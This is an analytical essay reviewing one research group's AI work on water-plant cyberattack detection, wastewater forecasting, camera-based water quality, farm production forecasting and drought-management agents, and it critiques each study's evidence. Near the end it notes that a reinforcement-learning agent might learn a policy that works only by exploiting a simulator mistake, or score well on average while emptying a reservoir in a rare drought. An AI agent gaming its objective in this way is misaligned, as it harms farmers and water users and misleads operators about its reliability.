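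The abstract also gives no false alarm rate. A detector that checks a plant every minute and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings would raise about 14 false alarms a day, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

The 2022 report has better evidence than Oldsmar that an attack can be subtle. In one SWaT scenario, the attackers imitated the system's usual patterns while changing the data, and Batarseh and colleagues argue that even an expert watching the screen might miss the attack. This happened in a laboratory, but it is the kind of case he needs to support his argument for AI.

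### Training on invented attacks

When a plant has no attack records, researchers can generate artificial ones. Batarseh's group uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to simulate what hacked data would look like, according to EEJournal's *New partnership uses AI to bolster efficiency, cybersecurity for water treatment* (2024), a reposted press release. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One produces artificial data, and the other learns to distinguish it from real data. As the second improves, the first learns to produce more convincing data. This lets engineers give a detector labelled examples of both normal and simulated hacked data before any real attack has happened.

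Sikder takes this approach in his dissertation, which combines synthetic SCADA data, data poisoned by a GAN and real records from wastewater plants. He uses this data to find outliers and, with recurrent neural networks such as LSTMs, to forecast overflows in extreme weather. *H2OGAN* adds a test at AlexRenew, a wastewater utility in Alexandria, Virginia, and presents it as confirmation that the method works in practice.

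A detector trained this way learns what its designers think an attack looks like. If the test data come from the same generator, a high score shows only that the detector recognises that generator's output. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same criticism of supervised detectors (those that learn from labelled attacks) in general. They can be very precise, but only for attacks that somebody has modelled.

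One alternative is to train a detector on normal operation and flag whatever departs from it, as the autoencoder does. *Deep-Learning Approach to the Detection and Localization of Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2018) applies this to a whole distribution network by learning the usual patterns of all its hydraulic processes. Kravchik and Shabtai, whose results the 2019 paper cites, detected 31 of 36 attacks without labelled examples. Such detectors can detect attacks that weren't known in advance, but they may also flag a storm or a day of maintenance.

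Even BATADAL, the standard synthetic dataset that Sikder and Batarseh recommend, is hard to use well. Ahmed (2025), in *Hybrid Ensemble Method for Detecting Cyber-Attacks in Water Distribution Systems*, lists stealthy attacks and an imbalance between normal and attack data among the dataset's problems. Imbalance can make a useless detector look good. For example, if 5% of the readings come from attacks, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate.

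### Fooling the detector

An attacker who knows that a plant uses AI may try to deceive the model as well as the operator. *Cyber Physical Attacks and Detection Methods in Water Distribution Systems*, a University of Alabama dissertation, tests a defence against such adversarial attacks and reports that it raised overall performance to 92%, though some errors remained.

A detector is harder to fool if it uses more than one kind of evidence. In *High-Fidelity Cyber and Physical Simulation of Water Distribution Systems. II*, Murillo, Taormina and colleagues simulate the computer network together with the water, aiming to locate attacks as well as detect them. Network traffic might reveal an intruder even when all the sensor readings look normal.

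Soft sensors could make the problem worse. Batarseh's group has built them for water plants, and according to EEJournal they could eventually replace some physical sensors, which are expensive and corrode. But a soft sensor calculates its value from other readings, so if those are false, its output may be false too. It is useful alongside a physical sensor, but a plant that removes the physical sensor to save money loses an independent check.

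Researchers could check whether these detectors work on systems they weren't trained on by training one on attacks from SWaT and testing it, unchanged, on attacks in ACWA. Failure would be a clear warning that the detector may not work in a city's plant, though success wouldn't prove that it does.

### Forecasting at real plants

The group has much better evidence for forecasting than for detecting attacks, because real plants have years of records on water levels and chemistry. DC Water's Blue Plains plant stores sewage and storm water in a tunnel about 24,300 feet long. In heavy rain the tunnel can fill and spill untreated water into the river. Operators can make room by pumping water out for faster chemical treatment, but that costs more than the usual biological treatment. They need about three to five hours' notice to do this efficiently.

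Batarseh and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict water levels over the next four hours from the previous 24 hours of data. They used half-hourly records from August 2018 to March 2022, with weather data, and kept 30% of the records for testing. To give rare floods more weight, they measured the model's error as the average of |y³ − ŷ³|, where y is the true level and ŷ the forecast. Cubing makes an error at a high level count for much more than the same error at a low one.

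On the test data the model detected 34 of 39 peaks, or 87.2%. That is a good result, but their formula divides the number of predicted peaks by the number of actual ones, so a false peak could make up for a missed one. They also admit that the model kept underestimating the level in part of the test period and failed to predict extremes there. Yet they write in their summary that the system predicted "every single overflow incident from 2018 to 2022", a period that was mostly training data.

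The optimisation part uses a genetic algorithm to plan the pumping. It simulates random schedules for the six pumps and rejects any that let the tunnel overflow. It then combines and slightly alters the cheapest of the rest, repeating the process until the cost stops falling. In simulation, this cut chemically treated water by 23% and overflows from 3.2 billion gallons to none. These reductions depend on operators following the advice and on the pumps and tunnel behaving as simulated. The project won the 2022 Intelligent Water Systems Challenge.

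In 2025, Sikder and Batarseh, in *Context-driven Deep Learning Forecasting for Wastewater Treatment Plants*, improved on this with a model called cP2O. It adds outside information such as river flow and population data, and forecasts a range as well as a single value. To learn the top of the range, the model uses a lopsided penalty:

- p × (y − ŷ) when the forecast is too low
- (1 − p) × (ŷ − y) when it is too high

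With p set to 0.95, the penalty for predicting one foot too low is 19 times the penalty for predicting one foot too high. The model therefore raises the line until only about 5% of readings should be above it.

cP2O cut the average percentage error by 22% for tunnel levels at Blue Plains and by 19% for nitrate at AlexRenew, compared with strong existing methods. These cuts are relative, so an error of 10% would fall to 7.8% or 8.1%. Its 90% ranges contained 90.5% of the readings. Another 3.6% were above the range, which is the dangerous kind of miss for a tunnel that might overflow. This is the group's most convincing work on water because it uses real data from two utilities, tests the model against strong alternatives and reports how uncertain the forecasts are, but it doesn't show that the model can detect an attack.

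AlexRenew seems to value the collaboration. According to EEJournal, the group presented its first results there in April 2024, and the utility has offered the group real-time data.

### Judging water from photographs

*HydroVision* tests whether ordinary cameras, which are cheaper than chemical sensors and don't touch the water, can measure water quality. Deshmukh, Wilchek and Batarseh matched images from 111 US Geological Survey monitoring sites with the nearest sensor readings and trained separate models for six water properties. They then tested the models on new images taken between November 2024 and February 2025.

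The table shows the best result for each property. R² is the share of the variation that a model explains, and a negative value means the model did worse than always guessing the average. Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the true values. Agreement (the concordance correlation coefficient) also measures how closely the predictions match those values, and the table reports it for the model with the highest correlation. A perfect score on all three is 1.

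| Property | R² in the original validation | Correlation on new images | Agreement on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dissolved organic matter | 0.898 | 0.792 | 0.707 |
| Chlorophyll-α | 0.678 | 0.404 | 0.347 |
| Chlorophylls | 0.788 | 0.129 | 0.091 |
| Phycocyanin (a pigment in some algae) | 0.779 | 0.150 | 0.095 |
| Suspended sediments | Negative | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Turbidity | 0.498 | 0.418 | 0.000 |

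Only the model for the first property still does well on the new images. The abstract cites that model's R² as a sign of its potential for real-world use, but doesn't mention that the other models' results fell sharply. The cameras take pictures every few minutes, so if the researchers split the original images at random, the validation set would have contained near-copies of the training images. That may partly explain the drop. The new images also came from late autumn and winter, when light and water look different. The researchers blame glare, uneven data and the limits of ordinary colour images, and they publish the poor results in full.

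### The boil-water notice of July 2024

The notice of 3 July 2024 followed a rise in turbidity that affected production at the Dalecarlia treatment plant, according to *HydroVision*. In the Virginia Tech podcast, Batarseh said treatment plants have no reason not to have preventive measures, and mentioned his lab's turbidity sensor and its work with DC Water.

None of that work comes close to showing that AI would have helped. The DC Water models forecast how much sewage is in a tunnel at Blue Plains, while Dalecarlia produces drinking water. ACWA's turbidity sensor measures water that has drained through pots of soil. HydroVision estimates turbidity in rivers, but on new images its estimates had zero agreement with the true values.

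The idea is still reasonable, because rain and river conditions affect turbidity and cP2O shows that adding outside data can improve forecasts at a treatment plant. Batarseh could test it by training a model on Dalecarlia's records up to the end of 2023 and running it on the first half of 2024, to see whether it gave a warning before 3 July and how many false warnings it produced. The plant would also need a useful way to respond, such as changing its chemical doses or storing clean water in advance.

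## Assuring AI that advises farmers and policymakers

The group's models for farming and agricultural policy mostly give advice rather than control machinery. A dairy farmer might use a production forecast to decide how many cows to keep, and an official might use one to set a subsidy. A wrong forecast doesn't set off an alarm or cause an immediate physical failure, so the farmer may discover the error only after selling cows.

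### Why normal years mislead

A forecasting model learns from past data, and a drought can bring conditions that data doesn't cover. If a model was trained on years with 20 to 30 inches of rain, when each extra inch added a little to the corn harvest, it has no sound basis for a forecast at 8 inches, when the crop may die.

A trade dispute causes a different problem. If the biggest foreign buyer imposes a tariff, a good harvest may no longer bring a good income, even when the weather and soil are the same as last year. Researchers call such a change in the data over time concept drift. *Enhancing Anomaly Detection in Agriculture by Considering the Impact of Concept Drift* (2023) warns that current anomaly detectors in farming overlook it, so they can give misleading results. Models can also fail when they are used in a new place. *AI in Agriculture* (2025) notes that a model trained on indoor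 farming may perform poorly outdoors in variable weather.

Batarseh's answer is to give models more context, meaning information from outside the farm, and to flag for them unusual events such as droughts, trade wars, recessions and pandemics, which he calls "outlier events".

### DeepAg

Gurrapu, Batarseh and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAg*, tried this on US production of 15 foods, including beef, milk, eggs and sherbet. None of the 15 is a crop. The method has five steps:

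1. Collect monthly production figures from the US Department of Agriculture, and daily values from 2000 to 2019 for gold, crude oil, two share indices (the Dow Jones and the S&P 500) and the VIX, which measures how volatile investors expect the market to be.
2. Scale everything to between 0 and 1, then compare the averages of two neighbouring stretches of time to bring out sudden changes.
3. Find outliers in the financial data with an isolation forest.
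4. Pair each food with the financial indices that have the highest correlation and "causation" scores.
5. Train an LSTM, the kind of network the group also uses for water, on past production, the chosen indices and the outliers. Train another without the outliers and compare them.

An isolation forest cuts the data at random, again and again, until each point is alone. Unusual points need fewer cuts. The score is

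s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of cuts that isolated the point and c is the number one would expect for a dataset of that size. If c is 10, a point isolated after two cuts scores 0.87 and one that took ten scores 0.5.

The engineer also sets in advance roughly what share of the points to flag. For monthly data, Gurrapu and colleagues calculated 2.2% for gold and the two share indices, or about five months in twenty years. A network can't learn much about trade wars or droughts from five examples. The outliers come only from financial markets, so the method would miss a cattle disease that didn't move share prices.

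Gurrapu and colleagues checked the flagged dates by hand against historical events and concluded that the algorithm had found every event, including COVID-19. But their financial data end in 2019, before the pandemic reached the markets. This kind of check is also weak because almost any month in twenty years has some event that could explain a flag.

The causation scores come from DoWhy, a software library that estimates causal effects from data using assumptions supplied by the user. The paper doesn't state those assumptions, which matter a great deal here. Milk production has a correlation of 0.803 with the Dow, but both rose over those two decades, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. A farmer told that the gold price has a strong causal effect on milk would reasonably want an explanation of how it does.

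### Did the outliers help?

The paper's results contradict the claim in its abstract that DeepAg with outliers beat both the version without them and the conventional models. The table shows the forecasting error (lower is better) for eight of the foods. The baseline is a form of linear regression, the best of five conventional models the team tried.

| Food | Baseline | DeepAg without outliers | DeepAg with outliers |
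|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 0.201 | 0.120 | 0.164 |
| Butter | 0.138 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Cheese | 0.139 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Chickens | 0.131 | 0.197 | 0.258 |
| Eggs | 0.134 | 0.501 | 0.708 |
| Milk | 0.093 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pork | 0.127 | 0.118 | 0.158 |
| Turkeys | 0.177 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

Adding outliers lowered the error for four of the 15 foods, raised it for five and made no difference for six. DeepAg beat the baseline on 12 foods without outliers and on 11 with them. Gurrapu and colleagues cite beef as evidence that outliers help, although adding them raised the error for beef from 0.120 to 0.164.

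The comparison with the baseline may not mean anything either. Milk's error is exactly 1 in both versions, and several minor foods have an error of 0. In the version with outliers, the five foods with the largest forecasts also have the five largest errors, in the same order. It looks as if someone rescaled DeepAg's errors across the foods to run from 0 to 1. If so, they mostly reflect how much of each food the country produces, and they can't be compared with the baseline's errors. If nobody rescaled them, the milk forecast was typically wrong by the whole range of past production.

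The final forecast for ice cream is 82.2 million without outliers and 12.0 million with them. Both versions have errors close to zero, yet their forecasts are too far apart for a dairy to plan around. The published charts for beef and chicken run to 2025, so anyone can now compare their forecasts with what farmers produced.

### From forecasts to causes

The A3 Lab has published newer work since DeepAg, which is now five years old. Its publication list includes *DeepFarm* (2022), by Wang, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which aims, according to its subtitle, to manage farm production "using Explainable Causality". That is a harder goal than forecasting. An explanation may correctly show that a model lowered its harvest forecast because a market index fell, but the farmer can't change the index. To manage production, farmers need to know the effects of changes they can make, such as using less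 fertiliser. The precision-farming chapter of *AI Assurance*, by Williams and colleagues, also covers agricultural economics.

In 2023 the group published papers on predicting the beef trade, detecting anomalies in agricultural trade, and "friendshoring" (moving trade towards political allies). Sikder, a co-author of *DeepAg*, returned to farm production in his 2025 dissertation. He argues that agricultural policy tends to react to events with short-term fixes, and that outlier detection would let farmers adjust sooner. His models measure associations, correlations and causes among domestic and global factors. The abstract describes the data used for the dissertation's water work but not for its farming work.

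Even an accurate forecast may not make a farmer better off. *Evaluating Digital Agriculture Recommendations with Causal Inference* (2022) finds that digital farming tools lack quantitative evidence of their benefits, partly because field experiments are slow and expensive. It proposes using ordinary farm records instead to estimate a tool's effect on yields. Batarseh's group could apply the same method to its own tools.

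### Putting farmers in the process

The 2024 review of cyber incidents in food and farming also proposes Farmer-Centered AI (FCAI), a way to build such tools. It adapts human-centred AI, in which people take part in designing, training and evaluating a system. Kulkarni and colleagues want farmers and AI to have equal importance, and they assign six assurance goals to five stages of development. Security applies to all five stages, and the other goals apply as follows.

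| Stage | What happens | Goals that enter |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sensors and drones record soil, crops, weather and animals | Security only |
| Data processing | Developers look for bias and gaps, and add outside information such as fertiliser rules and animal welfare | Ethical |
| Model development | Developers train and tune the model | None added |
| Evaluation | Developers measure accuracy, and farmers judge the predictions and explanations | Fair, trustworthy, explainable |
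| Use | Farmers receive recommendations, which the developers also evaluate for their effects on people and the environment | Safe |

The best argument for FCAI is that farmers know things about their fields that sensors don't record. In the review's example, a fertiliser tool gives bad advice because of a corrupted soil reading. A farmer who had tested that field in the spring might notice the error if the tool showed the reading behind its advice. The farmer's knowledge is independent evidence, like a reading from a gauge that isn't on the network.

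Other parts of the framework need more work. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that involving farmers could build confidence in AI, which "may result in Fairness". But farmers can be confident in an unfair tool, especially if those on the panel all run large farms. About 80% of US farms are small, so a better test of fairness would compare the tool's errors on small and large farms. The framework also addresses safety only at the end, although Batarseh's definition of assurance includes checks at every stage. By then, a developer may have trained the model to maximise yield without any limit on nitrogen.

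FCAI is still a proposal, and Kulkarni and colleagues report no trial of it with farmers. They suggest that testbeds like ACWA's soil beds could help with the shortage of farm data. They also expect adoption to depend on farmers' education, income and farm size. *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (2025) argues that people will hesitate to give AI full control of a farm if it can't explain its decisions.

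Testing with farmers is feasible. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes a programme running from 2025 to 2027 to test FarmerChat, an advice tool in India and Kenya. Farmers and agricultural advisers use it in the field while researchers watch where they get confused, run workshops and surveys, and analyse what people ask. FCAI needs a similar trial in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong, to find out whether farmers catch it.

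### Chip factories and irrigation

The group's latest policy model concerns competition for water between farms and semiconductor factories, which use large amounts of very pure water to clean and cool silicon wafers. In Taiwan, the chipmaker TSMC has competed with farms for water in drought years, according to *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* (2025).

Lauren Pincus, Dan Sobien and Batarseh analysed chip facilities, irrigation patterns and water stress in all 50 US states. *AI Model Helps Balance Water Needs For Farms And Semiconductor Growth* (2026), a Virginia Tech release reposted by Where The Food Comes From, describes the result as a causal model that can simulate policies and recommend the best options for each state. The model could show, for example, how a new factory in Arizona might affect irrigation in neighbouring states. The release reports no numerical findings or validation.

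The study appeared in a journal of the American Society of Civil Engineers. Its abstract, as quoted by Cardinal News, describes it as an analysis of the "geographical distribution" of chip facilities in relation to water stress, drought risk and falling groundwater. This description is more modest than the release's, because showing that factories are in dry places doesn't show how they affect the water.

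Batarseh points out that most US chip factories are in dry states such as Arizona, California and Texas. Those states were dry before the factories came, so factories and water stress would go together even if the factories used no water at all. To predict the effect of a new factory, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the climate. One standard method uses this formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z).

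X is whether a region has a factory, Y is the region's water level, and z is anything that affects both, such as climate or population growth. "do(X)" means that someone builds a factory there, rather than researchers finding one already there. The formula compares regions with the same z, then averages over all values of z.

The basic method works only if z includes every important common cause and if similar regions exist with and without factories. There are few chip factories, so good comparisons may be scarce. The method also assumes that a factory in one region doesn't affect other regions, but the Arizona example is about such effects. Records over time would help, because they show what changed after a factory opened. *Exploring Global Water Scarcity Dynamics Through Causal Discovery and Structural Causal Modelling* (Leijnse, Bierkens and Wanders, 2025) uses such records to study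 places where water is running short. Pincus, Sobien and Batarseh could test their model on a factory that opened years ago, using only data from before it opened to predict what happened to local groundwater and irrigation.

### Does saved water become spare water?

Batarseh says that making irrigation 10 or 20 percent more efficient would free water for industries such as chipmaking. That depends on where the "wasted" water was going. Suppose a farm takes 100 units from a river, its crops use 60 and the other 40 drain back. With better irrigation, the farm takes 80, but the crops still use 60, so 20 drain back. The river below the farm loses 60 units in both cases, so a factory there gains no water. Better irrigation does free water if the excess was evaporating from bare soil or draining somewhere nobody could use it.

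The release also gives agriculture's share of US freshwater withdrawals as about 70%, the usual estimate for the whole world. Irrigation accounts for 37% of US water use, second to power stations, according to the group's own 2024 review. The gap is too large to be explained by the slight difference in what the two figures measure. If the model used the higher figure, it would overestimate how much water better irrigation could save.

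### Agents that practise on simulated droughts

In July 2026, Batarseh moved from models that compare policies to AI agents that learn them. He said in Virginia Tech's *AI can predict and plan ahead for drought* that agents can learn irrigation schedules, reservoir releases and crop allocation through "trial-and-error simulations". They would balance saving water against stable yields and energy use, even as the weather changes. He didn't give an example of an agent doing this at a real reservoir.

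Such an agent tries an action in a simulator, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. A simple score might be

yield − a × water used − b × energy used.

Whoever sets a and b decides how much of the harvest is worth giving up to save water or energy, and the agent can't determine that through training. It may also learn a policy that works only because of a mistake in the simulator.

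Craig Ramseyer, a geographer at Virginia Tech, said in the same release that forecasters use AI alongside traditional physics-based weather models because AI models "generally have higher error predicting our most extreme events". This is a risk for these agents, because one trained on droughts milder than real ones could learn to keep too little water in reserve. Average scores could hide the problem, since an agent that saves a little water in 19 ordinary years and empties the reservoir in the twentieth may still score well on average.

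Under Batarseh's own definition of assurance, an agent would have to pass at least these checks before it controlled a reservoir:

- **Valid:** it does better than experienced operators did when given the same information.
- **Verified:** it never breaks fixed limits, such as a minimum reservoir level.
- **Robust:** it copes with the worst drought on record, which its developers kept out of training, and with a simulated one that is worse.
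- **Resilient:** it doesn't release too much water when someone falsifies a soil moisture or reservoir reading.
- **Explainable:** a farmer can find out why the agent cut the water supply.
- **Fair:** farms at the far end of the canal don't bear most of the shortage.
- **Ethical:** the people who depend on the water have a say in the values of a and b.

An agent that failed only the robustness check could still be useful in ordinary weeks if operators took over early in a drought. They would need a clear rule for when to take over, and the rule shouldn't depend on the agent's own forecast.
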